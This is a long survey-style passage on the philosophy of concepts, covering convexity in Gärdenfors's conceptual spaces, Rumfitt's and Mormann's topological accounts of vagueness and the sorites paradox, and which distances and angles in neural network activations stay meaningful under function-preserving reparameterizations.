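The best evidence for convexity comes from colour. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, named 330 colour chips one at a time (Kay and Cook, *World Color Survey*).

Jäger (2010), in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, tested Gärdenfors's hypothesis on these data. He first simplified the naming data with principal component analysis, keeping only the few patterns that account for most of the variation. He then examined the categories in CIELab, a colour space designed to make straight-line distances match visible differences. He concluded that the data support convex colour categories in all the languages.

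The result has two limits. Simplifying the data removes some of the irregular answers that could have made a category non-convex. Also, almost all the chips were highly saturated, so they lie near the outer surface of the range of colours. The midpoint between two of them is often a duller colour inside that range, which the speakers did not have to name.

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths studied how colour words change as people pass them on. Participants learned from examples how someone else had named certain colours, then named other colours. Their answers became the examples for the next participants, and this continued for thirteen generations. The naming systems became similar to those of real languages. Gärdenfors sees clear signs of convexity after only four generations in the five chains illustrated, but the researchers did not test for convexity.

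The philosopher Igor Douven tested convexity outside colour. He built a space of vessel shapes, with high, narrow vases and low, wide bowls, and asked people to classify the vessels. For each participant, he drew the smallest convex region around everything the person had called a bowl and checked whether it contained anything else. He did the same for vases. He found only a few exceptions, and none when he used the majority's answers.

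Other evidence is consistent with convexity but also with a weaker assumption. Dautriche and Chemla found that people tend to assume a word has two meanings if its examples fall into groups with a gap between them. People would also do this if they expected each meaning to form one connected region, convex or not.

### How the choice of distance matters

The boundaries between Voronoi regions are straight under Euclidean distance, but not always under other distance measures. For example, under city-block distance, the boundary between the regions of the prototypes (0,0) and (4,2) bends.

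| Point | Distance to (0,0) | Distance to (4,2) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 0) | 2.9 | 3.1 | first |
| (0.9, 4) | 4.9 | 5.1 | first |
| (1.9, 2), midway between them | 3.9 | 2.1 | second |

The first category is not convex, because it contains the points (2.9, 0) and (0.9, 4) but not their midpoint, (1.9, 2). It is also not convex if "between" means "on some shortest city-block route", because one such route between the two points passes through that midpoint.

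Gärdenfors can reply that distance within a domain is Euclidean, so properties, at least, remain convex. Hernández-Conde considers this circular, because Gärdenfors also uses a good Euclidean fit to test whether dimensions belong to the same domain. The evidence for this fit comes from experiments on a few perceptual domains, such as colour and sound, and may not carry over to others. The fit is also imperfect, since the best-fitting exponent in the general distance formula was 1.7 rather than the Euclidean 2 in a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai.

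How much this matters depends on the size of the failure. With the prototypes in the table, the boundary under city-block distance passes through (3,0) and (1,4). Their midpoint, (2,2), is a full unit from the boundary at (1,2). With an exponent of 1.7, the corresponding gap is only about 0.2, which an experiment could easily miss because most categories are so vague. An exponent of 1.7 therefore refutes the claim that regions must be exactly convex, but they could still be nearly convex.

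City-block distance causes a more serious problem for concepts that span several domains, which is where Gärdenfors uses it. Bechberger and Kühnberger give the example of "child" in a space of age and height. If a newborn of 0.5 metres and a twelve-year-old of 1.5 metres are both children, a one-year-old of 1.4 metres lies on a shortest city-block route between them. A region that is convex under city-block distance must include such impossible children, so its shape cannot represent the fact that height increases with age. Gärdenfors's definition of a concept allows the correlation to be stored separately, but then the region alone does not describe the concept.

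Even with Euclidean distance, convexity can fail if the categorization favors some categories over others. Hernández-Conde considers someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but few foxes, and so more readily calls an unfamiliar animal a dog. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that category the person has seen. The factor is 2 for a single fox and close to 1 for hundreds of dogs. Suppose that on some dimension the fox prototype is at 0 and the dog prototype at 3. An animal at −2 counts as a fox, because its weighted distance is 4 from the fox prototype and about 5 from the dog prototype. An animal at −4 counts as a dog, because the distances are 8 and about 7. The dog region lies on both sides of the fox region, so it is disconnected and not convex.

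As Hernández-Conde acknowledges, psychologists would have to test whether people weight distances like this. Other ways of favouring a familiar category can keep both regions convex. If similarity follows the Gaussian curve e^(−d²), multiplying it by a bias, as Nosofsky does, adds a constant to the squared distance. The squared terms still cancel, so the boundary stays straight. With Shepard's exponential curve, the bias adds a constant to the distance itself, which bends the boundary and makes one of the two regions non-convex.

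### Star-shaped regions and good design

Hernández-Conde proves that, for unweighted distances, sorting by the nearest prototype always gives star-shaped regions. Suppose O belongs to the category with prototype P, and X lies between O and P. If another prototype Q were closer to X than P is, the path from O to Q through X would be shorter than the distance from O to P. Q would then be closer to O than P is, which contradicts the assumption. So X must belong to P's category too. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it also covers city-block distance. It does not cover weighted distances, as the example with dogs on both sides of the foxes shows.

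Hernández-Conde suggests star-shapedness only as a guideline, because some concepts violate even this. Swans can be black or white but are hardly ever grey, and apples can be red or green but not every colour in between. Gärdenfors answers that the concept of a swan depends on shape, not colour. This is plausible for swans, but the reply needs a general criterion for which domains belong to a concept. Otherwise a defender of convexity could drop any domain where a concept is not convex.

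Hernández-Conde also objects that many objects, including apples, do not have convex shapes. But each point in a space of shapes stands for a whole shape, so a dent in an apple does not make a dent in the region that apples occupy. In Douven's experiment, bowls filled a convex region even though they are hollow. Hernández-Conde grants that the lack of a known convex representation for apple shapes does not prove that there is none.

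Gärdenfors's general reply to the criticism is that convexity is an empirical hypothesis that could be false, not a logical consequence of the theory. He has also come to regard convexity as only part of what makes a concept natural. "Not black" can be as convex as "red", but it tells us very little about an object's colour. In *What are natural concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors (2019) propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good system has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Each concept has a prototype that represents its members well, the prototypes are easy to tell apart, and people can learn the system from a few examples.

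They sum up these demands by requiring that members of a concept be as similar as possible to each other and as different as possible from everything else. Terry Regier and colleagues had already scored colour categories this way, by adding up the similarities of all pairs of colours in the same category, then adding 1 minus the similarity for each pair in different categories.

In a simple example, four shades lie at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, and the similarity of two shades is 1 minus a quarter of the distance between them. Grouping 0 with 1 and 3 with 4 scores 1.5 for similarity within categories and 3 for dissimilarity between them, or 4.5 in total. Grouping 0 with 4 and 1 with 3, which is not convex, scores only 2.5. Separating 0 from the other three is convex but scores 3.5. The score therefore distinguishes between two groupings that both satisfy the convexity rule.

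The design criteria apply to a whole system of concepts, so whether "red" is natural depends on which other colour words people have. A system with more concepts is more informative but harder to remember, so someone has to decide how to balance the criteria. There also may not be a single best system. On a disc, for example, rotating the best division gives another that is equally good. Douven and Gärdenfors developed the proposal mainly for colour, where the evidence for convexity was already strongest.

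### Combining concepts

The simplest way to combine two concepts is to take the overlap of their regions, as in "red and round". The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, because anything between two of its members lies in both regions. The regions for "not red" and "red or green" are usually not convex, and topological theories handle such concepts differently.

Overlaps are harder to handle when membership comes in degrees. A graded concept is convex if any point between two others belongs to it at least as much as one of them does. Tull (2021), in *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, shows that multiplying the degrees of two convex concepts can produce a concept that isn't convex. Suppose membership is 1 − x/2 in one concept and (y² + 1)/2 in another, with x and y between 0 and 1. Both concepts are convex, but their product is 0.5 at (0,0) and at (1,1),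 and only about 0.47 halfway between. Tull proposes allowing only concepts whose degree of membership has a logarithm that never curves upwards. These include bell-shaped concepts and all ordinary convex regions, and products of such concepts are always convex.

"Pet fish" causes a different problem. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a trout. Suppose its typicality is 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish. Multiplying the scores gives 0.12, and taking the lower one gives 0.3. Under either rule, a guppy can't score higher as a pet fish than it does as a pet or as a fish.

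The philosopher Jerry Fodor used cases like "pet fish" to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes. People can understand endlessly many new phrases, and the best explanation is that they work out the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. If the prototype of "pet fish" does not follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish", then prototypes aren't the meanings that people combine. Fodor concluded that simple concepts have no internal structure.

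Gärdenfors can answer that concepts are regions, and regions do combine. Suppose pets occupy the interval from 0 to 6 on some dimension and fish the interval from 4 to 10, with prototypes in the middle, at 3 and 7. The region for "pet fish" is the overlap, from 4 to 6, and its middle, 5, is 2 units from each prototype. A central pet fish can therefore be an unusual pet and an unusual fish. But people also know that pet fish often live in bowls, which they learn from pet fish and could not infer from the regions for "pet" and "fish". A defender of prototypes can say that people combine concepts first and then add what they know from experience. This fits how people understand unfamiliar phrases, but it concedes to Fodor that the full prototype does not come from the parts.

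The meaning of many phrases is not the overlap of their words' regions. White wine is yellowish, and paint of the same colour would not count as white. Gärdenfors suggests that "white" here refers to the colours whose place in the range of wine colours is roughly that of white among all colours. A stone lion is not a lion, so "stone" has to replace some of the regions for "lion", such as those for material and behaviour, and keep the region for shape. These rules explain the examples, but they require people to know which domains to change.

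Relations sometimes fit the theory well. "Taller than" is a convex region in a space of pairs of heights. If the first person is taller in each of two pairs, the first height is also greater when the pairs are averaged. "Differs in height from" is not convex, because the pairs (1.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 1.6) have the midpoint (1.7, 1.7), where the heights are equal. A relation such as "cousin of" depends on family history, and no obvious dimension of similarity captures it. Fodor's example of grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists combines several relations with the quantifier "most". People understand the description at once, although they have no prototype for it. Scholz notes that Gärdenfors's theory allows symbolic thought alongside conceptual spaces, so it can treat some of these concepts symbolically.

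Whether an abstract concept is convex depends on which dimensions we use. On the number line, 3 and 5 are prime but 4 is not, so "prime" is not convex. If we arrange numbers by how many divisors they have, the primes all lie at 2 and "prime" becomes convex. We can make any concept convex this way if we are free to choose the dimensions. The convexity of an abstract concept is therefore informative only if we have independent evidence for the space, as we do for colour.

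## Concepts as regions of a topological space

In Gärdenfors's theory, whether a category is convex can depend on the metric, and combinations such as "not red" usually aren't convex. Topological theories keep his prototypes but replace the distances with simpler information about which prototypes are closest to each thing. The philosopher Ian Rumfitt set out the simplest version in his book *The Boundary Stones of Thought* (2015), and Mormann extended it in 2021.

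Rumfitt wanted to fit vague words into classical logic. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought this was impossible. He compared a concept to an area in a plane and insisted on a sharp boundary, because he thought the law of excluded middle (everything is either red or not red) required one. Rumfitt follows the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, who held that colour words get their meaning from typical cases, not from boundaries. Sainsbury compared these cases to magnetic poles that attract whatever resembles them, and Rumfitt calls them poles. Rumfitt's theory keeps the law of excluded middle without requiring a sharp boundary.

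### From closest poles to concepts

A polar space consists of a set of things, some of which are poles, and a rule m that gives each thing x a set m(x) of closest poles. Everything has at least one closest pole, and each pole is its own only closest pole. The rule determines the interior and the closure of any set A:

- int(A) contains the members of A whose closest poles all belong to A.
- cl(A) contains the members of A and everything else that has at least one closest pole in A.

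A set is open if it equals its interior, and regular open if it equals the interior of its closure. In this theory, concepts are the regular open sets.

Suppose a language has words for red and yellow but not orange, and consider five shades. R is typical red and Y is typical yellow. The shade x1 is closer to R, x3 is closer to Y, and x2 is equally close to both.

The closure of {R} is {R, x1, x2}, because R is among the closest poles of x1 and x2. The interior of this closure is {R, x1}, which is the concept "red". It excludes x2 because x2's other closest pole, Y, is not in the closure. The set {R} is open but is not a concept, because taking its closure and then the interior gives {R, x1} instead of {R}.

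To negate a concept, we take the interior of everything outside it. The shades outside "red" are x2, x3 and Y, but the interior excludes x2 because R is one of the poles closest to x2. "Not red" is therefore {x3, Y}. To join two concepts with "or", we take the union of their sets, then the closure, then the interior. The union of "red" and "not red" is {R, x1, x3, Y}. Its closure also includes x2, so "red or not red" covers all five shades.

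| Shade | Closest poles | Red? | Not red? | Red or not red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | yes | no | yes |
| x1 | R | yes | no | yes |
| x2 | R and Y | no | no | yes |
| x3 | Y | no | yes | yes |
| Y | Y | no | yes | yes |

The five shades form 32 sets, of which 13 are open but only four are regular open: "red", "not red", the whole space and the empty set. These four obey all the laws of classical logic. For example, negating "not red" gives "red" again. In general, n poles give exactly 2ⁿ concepts, even if there are infinitely many shades.

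There is an independent reason to allow an "or" that adds new members. In *Vagueness and Intuitionistic Logic*, Rumfitt considers a set that contains every wavelength in some range except one. This set is open in the ordinary topology of the number line, but it is hard to believe that the meaning of a word like "red" could have such a gap. Taking the closure and then the interior fills the gap, so the set is not regular open.

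### The sorites paradox

Rumfitt applies the theory to an ancient puzzle, the sorites. A row of 100 tubes of paint runs from clearly red to clearly orange, and nobody can see a difference between neighbouring tubes. So it seems that no red tube stands immediately before one that is not red. But tube 100 is not red, so tube 99 can't be red either. After 99 steps of this reasoning, we conclude that tube 1 is not red, although it clearly is.

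The assumption must be false, and in classical logic it follows that some red tube stands immediately before a tube that isn't red. This seems to give "red" a sharp boundary. The philosopher Crispin Wright avoids the conclusion by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which the falsity of "there is no such pair" does not imply that there is one. Rumfitt accepts the conclusion but considers it harmless. The conclusion amounts to a long "or" sentence with one part for each of the 99 neighbouring pairs, and on his account of "or", the whole sentence can be true even if none of its parts is.

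In the row of shades R, x1, x2, x3, Y, none of the four neighbouring pairs consists of a red shade followed by one that is not red. The pairs containing x2 fail because x2 is in neither "red" nor "not red". To evaluate the sentence "some red shade comes immediately before one that is not red", Rumfitt treats the row as one point in a space of rows, whose poles are rows of typical shades. A sentence is true in such a space if it holds however we assign each borderline case to one of its closest poles. Since only x2 has two closest poles, the row also has two, namely R, R, R, Y, Y and R, R, Y, Y, Y. Both contain a red shade immediately before a yellow one, so the sentence is true of the row. But the change comes at a different place in each, so the theory doesn't locate a boundary between red and not red.

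Zach objects in *Rumfitt on Truth-Grounds, Negation, and Vagueness* that this space is far too large. With two poles for each of 100 tubes, it has 2¹⁰⁰ poles, and each additional tube doubles the number although the meaning of "red" stays the same. He also worries that an inference about two tubes might be valid in a space of pairs but not in the larger space. This can't happen if the poles combine as in the example, because the truth of a sentence about two tubes depends only on the poles closest to those tubes. Most of the additional poles are also unused. In the space for five shades, only two of the 32 poles are closest to the row.

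Zach also asks whether the theory explains what goes wrong in the paradox. Each step relies on a claim of the form "it is not the case that this tube is red and the next one is not". For the five shades, the first and last of these claims are true, and the two that involve x2 are neither true nor false. None of the claims is false, which may explain why each step seems acceptable even though their conjunction is false.

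The theory still has a sharp line between x1, which is red, and x2, which is a borderline case. Mormann shows that in these spaces the boundary of a boundary is always the same boundary, here {x2}, so the borderline cases of "borderline case" are just the original borderline cases. He sees this as an advantage because it prevents an endless series of further boundaries and agrees with the philosopher Susanne Bobzien's logic of clear and unclear cases. But the step from x1 to x2 is just as abrupt. Rumfitt admits that a similar model for "tall" is an idealisation, since no exact set of heights contains those of all and only the tall men.

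Rumfitt also concedes that he has no argument that every vague word depends on contrasting poles. For other words, the strongest general requirement may be that their regions are open. "Or" then gives the union of two sets, so "red or not red" would leave out x2, and the resulting logic is Wright's. Rumfitt says that his book dismissed this alternative too early. In *The Boundary Stones of Thought, by Ian Rumfitt*, a review of the book, Fritz notes that the argument for classical logic uses classical reasoning that an intuitionist would reject. So it can't convert an opponent, though it can show that a defender of classical logic has a consistent account of vagueness.

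### Degrees of typicality

In a polar space, a shade is either a pole or not, so all the reds other than typical red have the same status. Mormann allows finer distinctions by using a wider class of spaces, which the Russian mathematician Pavel Alexandroff described in the 1930s. In an Alexandroff space, the intersection of any collection of open sets is open, even if the collection is infinite. The ordinary number line fails this condition. The intervals from −1/n to 1/n are all open, but the only point they share is 0, and the set containing only 0 is not open.

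Mormann's reason for the condition is that a concept we apply to the world should still apply after a small change in the thing it describes. If infinitely many vague concepts could overlap in a single point, we could combine them into a perfectly precise one by logic alone.

Every point in an Alexandroff space has a smallest open set around it, and this gives the points an order. A point y ranks at least as high as x if every open set that contains x also contains y. Mormann takes this to mean that y is at least as typical as x, because it has every property that x has. In a polar space the order has one step, from ordinary things to poles. Combining a polar space for colour with one for size gives two steps. A medium-sized orange ball ranks below a medium-sized ball of typical red, which ranks below a typically large ball of typical red. Rumfitt seems to have overlooked that the combined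 space is not polar, but Mormann finds that his solution to the sorites does not depend on the space being polar.

Mormann also requires every point to have at least one pole at or above it. Each pole p then has its own concept, int(cl({p})), and all other concepts are combinations of these. This requirement excludes scales with no most typical case, such as one on which a larger giant is always a better example of a giant. The only regular open sets on such a scale are the whole scale and the empty set.

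The order ranks only some pairs of things by typicality. It doesn't rank the medium-sized red ball against a large orange one. A robin ranks above a penguin only if it belongs to every open set that contains the penguin, so an open set for birds that swim would make the two incomparable, even though people find robins more typical birds. When the order does rank two things, it doesn't measure how much more typical one is than the other.

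### Voronoi cells and thick boundaries

Mormann proves that his approach can reproduce every division of the plane that Gärdenfors obtains from a finite set of prototypes. He treats the prototypes of a Voronoi tessellation as poles and defines m(x) as the set of poles closest to x. This set has one member if x is inside a cell and two or more if x is on a border. The concept int(cl({p})) contains exactly the points whose only closest pole is p, which are the points inside p's cell. The topological concepts therefore have the same members and borders as the Voronoi cells.

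In the earlier example with prototypes (0,0) and (4,3), the point (2, 1.5) lies on the border, so both prototypes are its closest poles.

Since Voronoi borders have no width, a shade is a borderline case only if it is exactly as close to one prototype as to another. Douven and colleagues called this the thickness problem, because real borderline cases are much more common. The problem also affects Rumfitt's solution to the sorites, which needs at least one borderline tube, and many to be realistic. If the 100 tubes are evenly spaced and the first and last are the poles, the halfway point falls between tubes 50 and 51, so there is still a sharp boundary between tube 50, which is red, and tube 51, which is not.

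Douven and colleagues give each concept an area of typical cases instead of a single prototype. They pick one point from each area, draw the Voronoi borders, and repeat this for every possible choice. Overlaying all the diagrams gives a "collated" Voronoi diagram, in which the borders cover a band. For example, if typical reds lie between 0 and 1 on a line and typical oranges between 5 and 7, the border halfway between the chosen points can be anywhere from 2.5 to 4. All shades in that interval are borderline.

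The thickness problem does not arise for Mormann, because any number of things can have two closest poles. His example is a space with two poles and infinitely many other points, all of them borderline. A polar space can therefore represent a boundary of any thickness, but it can't predict how thick the boundary will be. The collated diagram does predict this, since the width of the band follows from the areas of typical cases. We can put the result into a polar space by giving everything in the band two closest poles, but the distances still explain the band's width.

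### "Not" and "or"

Convex regions can represent "and", but Mormann argues that they can't represent the other basic operations of logic, even if we enlarge a region until it is convex. Suppose colors lie along a line, with green between yellow and blue. The shades that are not green lie on both sides of green, so the smallest convex region that contains them all is the whole line, including green.

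A similar repair for "or", which takes the smallest convex region containing both concepts, breaks the distributive law of logic. Nothing is both green and blue, so "yellow, or both green and blue" should cover only the yellows, from 0 to 1. Under that law, the phrase is equivalent to "yellow or green, and also yellow or blue". The smallest convex region for "yellow or green" runs from 0 to 3, and the one for "yellow or blue" runs from 0 to 5. Their overlap runs from 0 to 3, so it includes all the greens.

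Regular open sets satisfy the distributive law and the other laws of classical logic, but they no longer separate natural concepts from unnatural ones, since "red or green" is a regular open set just as "red" is. In *Topological Aspects of Epistemology and Metaphysics*, Mormann says that "red or green" is unnatural because its region is in separate pieces, and that no language has a simple word for such a combination. But if five colours lie along a line, 15 of their 31 non-empty combinations are in one piece, including "red, yellow or green". Mormann accepts that a natural concept must meet further conditions besides being in one piece.

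He objects that people reason with negations and disjunctions all the time, so a theory of concepts that leaves them out is seriously incomplete. He does not claim that "not red" is natural in the same sense as "red". Gärdenfors can reply that he proposed convexity as a condition only on natural concepts. The two theories then concern different questions, and someone could hold that basic colour concepts are convex and that people combine them by the rules for regular open sets.

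### Lines and circles of colours

The algebra of concepts depends only on the number of poles, so five colours arranged in a line and five arranged in a circle both have the same algebra of 2⁵ = 32 concepts.

Mormann therefore adds a relation of contact. Two concepts are in contact if their closures share at least one point. For two colours, this means that some shade has both of their poles among its closest poles. In a small model where the shades are whole numbers, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are the poles, or typical shades, of red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each even number from 2 to 8 is a borderline case between its neighbours, so only the four pairs of neighbouring colours are in contact. Adding 10 as a borderline case between 9 and 1 turns the line of shades into a circle and puts purple in contact with red.

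Contact distinguishes the line from the circle, but it also reintroduces a simple distance. Red is three contacts away from blue on the line, but only two on the circle, by way of purple. These counts form a crude metric on the five colours, in which all neighbouring colours are equally far apart.

### Where the closest poles come from

Even if the topology itself doesn't require a metric, someone has to determine which poles are closest to each point. If we do this using distances, we still have to choose a metric. With the earlier prototypes (0,0) and (4,2), the point (2.9, 0) is closer to (0,0) by city-block distance but closer to (4,2) by Euclidean distance (about 2.3 against 2.9), so the two metrics give different polar topologies.

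Polar spaces are also sensitive to context. If Sweden and Hungary are poles, the change of context in Tversky's experiment changes which one is closest to Austria for many people. This changes the polar topology, because its open sets depend on which pole is closest, even though the ordinary topology of the space can stay the same.

Mormann replies that m doesn't have to come from a full metric and that some conceptual spaces may not have one. Researchers could ask people which typical colours a shade resembles most. Comparing each of the 330 chips of the World Color Survey with ten typical colours takes at most 3,300 comparisons, while a complete table of dissimilarities covers 54,285 pairs of chips. Mormann acknowledges that his approach doesn't settle which topology is correct, but he considers a topology easier to find than a metric.

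But if we put no limits on m, any way of sorting things can produce a polar space if we pick one member of each category as its pole and make it the only closest pole of the other members. "Grue" is then a regular open set if we pick a green stone examined before the date as its pole and assign the blue stones examined later to it. The topology can't exclude "grue" without evidence about which stones people find alike, which Gärdenfors also relies on in his answer to Goodman. Mormann had already connected Goodman's puzzle in 1993 with an older debate about whether the geometry of space is a matter of fact or convention.

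### Degrees of similarity

A polar space also loses information that people use when they reason about vague cases. Suppose tubes 50 and 51 are both borderline between red and orange, and tube 50 is slightly redder. Most people would accept that if tube 51 is red, so is tube 50. But both poles are among the closest to each tube, so we may assign tube 50 to orange and tube 51 to red. That conditional is false under this assignment, so the theory does not count it as true. A collated Voronoi diagram does count it as true, because every choice of prototypes gives a single border, and whenever tube 51 is on the red side, tube 50 is too.

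The same loss weakens Mormann's account of good conceptual design. Douven and Gärdenfors demand that prototypes be easy to tell apart. Mormann translates this into the condition that the regions of different poles do not overlap. But two almost identical shades meet this condition if both are poles, so it doesn't express the original demand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* cites Rosch and other psychologists who think the structure of vague concepts lies in graded similarity instead of membership. Such a theory needs at least some of the comparisons that polar spaces discard.

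Mahoozi's dissertation *Philosophy of Vagueness*, which Mormann co-supervised, builds on the polar approach by dividing a concept and its surroundings into three layers. For "red", the first layer is the typical case R, the second contains almost typical cases such as x1, and the third contains borderline cases such as x2. Only the first two layers belong to the concept. Mahoozi rejects the principle that a shade indistinguishable from a red one must also be red, but keeps a weaker version of it. She also holds that sentences about borderline cases have no truth value, and disagrees with Rumfitt, who, as she reads him, gives them a third truth value.

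Mahoozi points out a difficulty for Gärdenfors's account of vagueness that also affects polar spaces. When a child learns to recognise typical borderline cases, those cases become prototypes themselves and the space divides in a new way. In the five-shade example, learning the word "orange" would turn x2 into a pole. The number of concepts would rise from four to eight, and x2 would change from a borderline case of "red" to a clear case of "not red", even though the shade and its similarity to the others stayed the same.

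## Which distances and angles in a neural network carry meaning

Gärdenfors and Mormann both need people's judgements to establish which shades are close to which. In a neural network, anyone can compute distances and angles from the activations. But another network can compute exactly the same function with different distances and angles between its activations.

### The same function in different coordinates

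The angle between two activations can change while the network's behavior stays the same. Suppose a layer produces the activation (1,0) for one input and (1,1) for another. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.71. A readout in the next layer has the weights (1,1), so it adds the two coordinates and gives 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. If the first layer's weights change so that the second coordinate is ten times as large, the activations become (1,0) and (1,10), which are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.10. Changing the readout's weights to (1, 0.1) keeps its outputs at 1 and 2.

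Multiplying every activation h by any invertible matrix D, and the weights W that are applied to it by the inverse of D, leaves the result unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, rewrote two small image classifiers in this way, and all their predictions stayed the same. The cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average in a classifier of handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one trained on photographs. In both, about two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. The sizes of these changes are arbitrary because they depend on the matrices Cain chose, but the results show that an activation's nearest neighbours can change without affecting the network's predictions.

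Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about a model, as opposed to one particular set of weights, must hold under every rewriting that the model's architecture allows. Researchers therefore have to state which changes they regard as only changes of description. Yao and colleagues compare three groups of transformations, each containing the one before. Isometries are shifts, rotations and reflections. Similarities also include uniform scaling, and affine maps include every other invertible linear change, such as stretching one coordinate. Isometries preserve distances and angles. Similarities in general preserve angles but not distances, and affine maps in general preserve neither. All three preserve straight lines, the dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces intersect.

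A claim that holds under a larger group of transformations is stronger because it depends on fewer assumptions. An analysis with several steps is usually only as strong as its weakest step. Suppose a researcher finds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, compares it with other directions by cosine, and then fixes its length. The first step is valid under affine maps, the second only under similarities, and the third only under isometries. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that all research on the insides of language models should state which hypotheses its evidence can't tell apart.

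Yao and colleagues accept that training produces a single set of weights, and that its distances are facts about the network people actually use. But they reply that these facts concern the weights and the training procedure, and that researchers must check whether they recur in other training runs. Some evidence suggests that they partly do. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ranked pairs of texts by the distance between their activations in each of ten language models. For middle layers, the rankings of two models correlated at 0.62 on average. Training evidently favours some geometries over others, although this correlation leaves room for many arbitrary differences.

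### What a transformer's weights allow

Some rewritings require adding new parts to the network. Most large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and layers typically rescale it to a standard size before reading it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. For (1,1) the root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm leaves the vector unchanged. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold gives (1,10), whose root mean square is about 7.1, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.14, 1.41). Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold then gives (0.14, 0.14) instead of (1,1). The error differs from input to input, so no fixed weights can correct it. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so later weights can undo the rotation.

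Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes which rotations and reflections of the residual stream can leave the network's function unchanged. With RMSNorm, all of them can, but LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, so only those that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place can. These rotations and reflections preserve distances and angles. Enlarging the whole stream changes distances but leaves the function almost unchanged, because the normalization's rescaling step cancels the enlargement. Ratios of distances are therefore more reliable than the distances themselves.

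Some common statistics change even under a rotation. Parallel analysis estimates how many dimensions a set of activations uses. It shuffles each coordinate separately across the activations, then counts the directions in which the original set varies more than the shuffled one. Suppose half the activations in a large set are at (1,1) and half at (−1,−1). Their variance along the diagonal is 2. Shuffling reduces it to about 1, so the method counts one dimension. A rotation by 45 degrees moves the points to (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0). Shuffling now leaves the variance at 2, so the method counts zero dimensions. In Karasan's tests on language models, rotations that preserved the model's function changed 1,141 of 1,200 such counts.

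Attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier words, allows much more freedom. An attention head computes a query vector for the current word and a key vector for each earlier word. It multiplies the query and key coordinate by coordinate and adds the products to get a score, which determines how much the head takes from that word. In the first example, we can treat (1,0) and (1,1) as keys and the readout (1,1) as a query. Stretching the keys tenfold in the second coordinate changes the angle between them, but shrinking the query to (1, 0.1) restores the scores. Yao and colleagues show that the weights can apply any invertible linear map to the keys if they apply the matching inverse to the queries. This freedom preserves no fixed inner product between keys. For example, doubling all the keys and halving all the queries keeps every score the same but makes every inner product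 between keys four times as large. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) mentions the same freedom in the values, the vectors that carry the content a head passes on.

Many models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. This limits the possible rewritings to rotating and scaling each pair. But different pairs can be scaled by different amounts, so cosines between keys can still change.

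This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but it could discard keys for different words in two networks that compute the same function. They propose comparing two keys by how much the scores would change, on average over the queries, if one replaced the other. With the single query in the example, the two keys differ by 1 on this measure both before and after the stretch.

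All these changes happen inside the attention head and leave the residual stream unchanged. The cosine between two residual-stream vectors can therefore be a property of the model, even though the cosine between two keys is not. An angle must stay the same under every rewriting to carry meaning, but this alone does not show that it corresponds to a similarity in meaning.

### Probes and displacements

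As the four-point example showed, stretching a coordinate multiplies that component of a displacement (an arrow between activations) but divides the matching probe weight by the same factor. Researchers nevertheless often steer a model by adding a probe's weights to its activations. Suppose the probe is the readout from the first example. Before the second coordinate is stretched tenfold, adding the weights (1, 1) raises the readout by 2. Afterwards, adding the new weights (1, 0.1) raises it by only 1.01. The two networks give the same output for every input, but what looks like the same intervention changes their readouts by different amounts.

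Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that is consistent under all invertible linear maps is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. The rule given by an inner product is consistent only under isometries, or under similarities if the displacement's length doesn't matter.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a principle for choosing the right inner product. They studied the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of a context vector λ with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then makes each word's probability proportional to e^(λ·γ). As with queries and keys, any invertible linear map can be applied to the word vectors without changing the probabilities,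 provided the matching inverse is applied to the context vectors. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which inner product is right.

Park, Choe and Veitch called an inner product causal if any two concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular under it. Male versus female and English versus French are two such concepts, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English to Russian don't qualify, because a word can't make both at once.

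Suppose the vectors for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1). The step from male to female is (1,0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1,1) for both sexes. The cosine between these two steps is 0.71 under the standard inner product.

Testing candidate inner products on every pair of concepts would be impractical, so Park, Choe and Veitch added an assumption. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on the other. This led them to the formula

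⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how much the word vectors vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. For the four words, its rows are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and the rows of its inverse are (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The inner product of (1,0) and (1,1) is then 4 − 4 = 0, so the two steps are perpendicular. They remain so if the second coordinate is ten times as large, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

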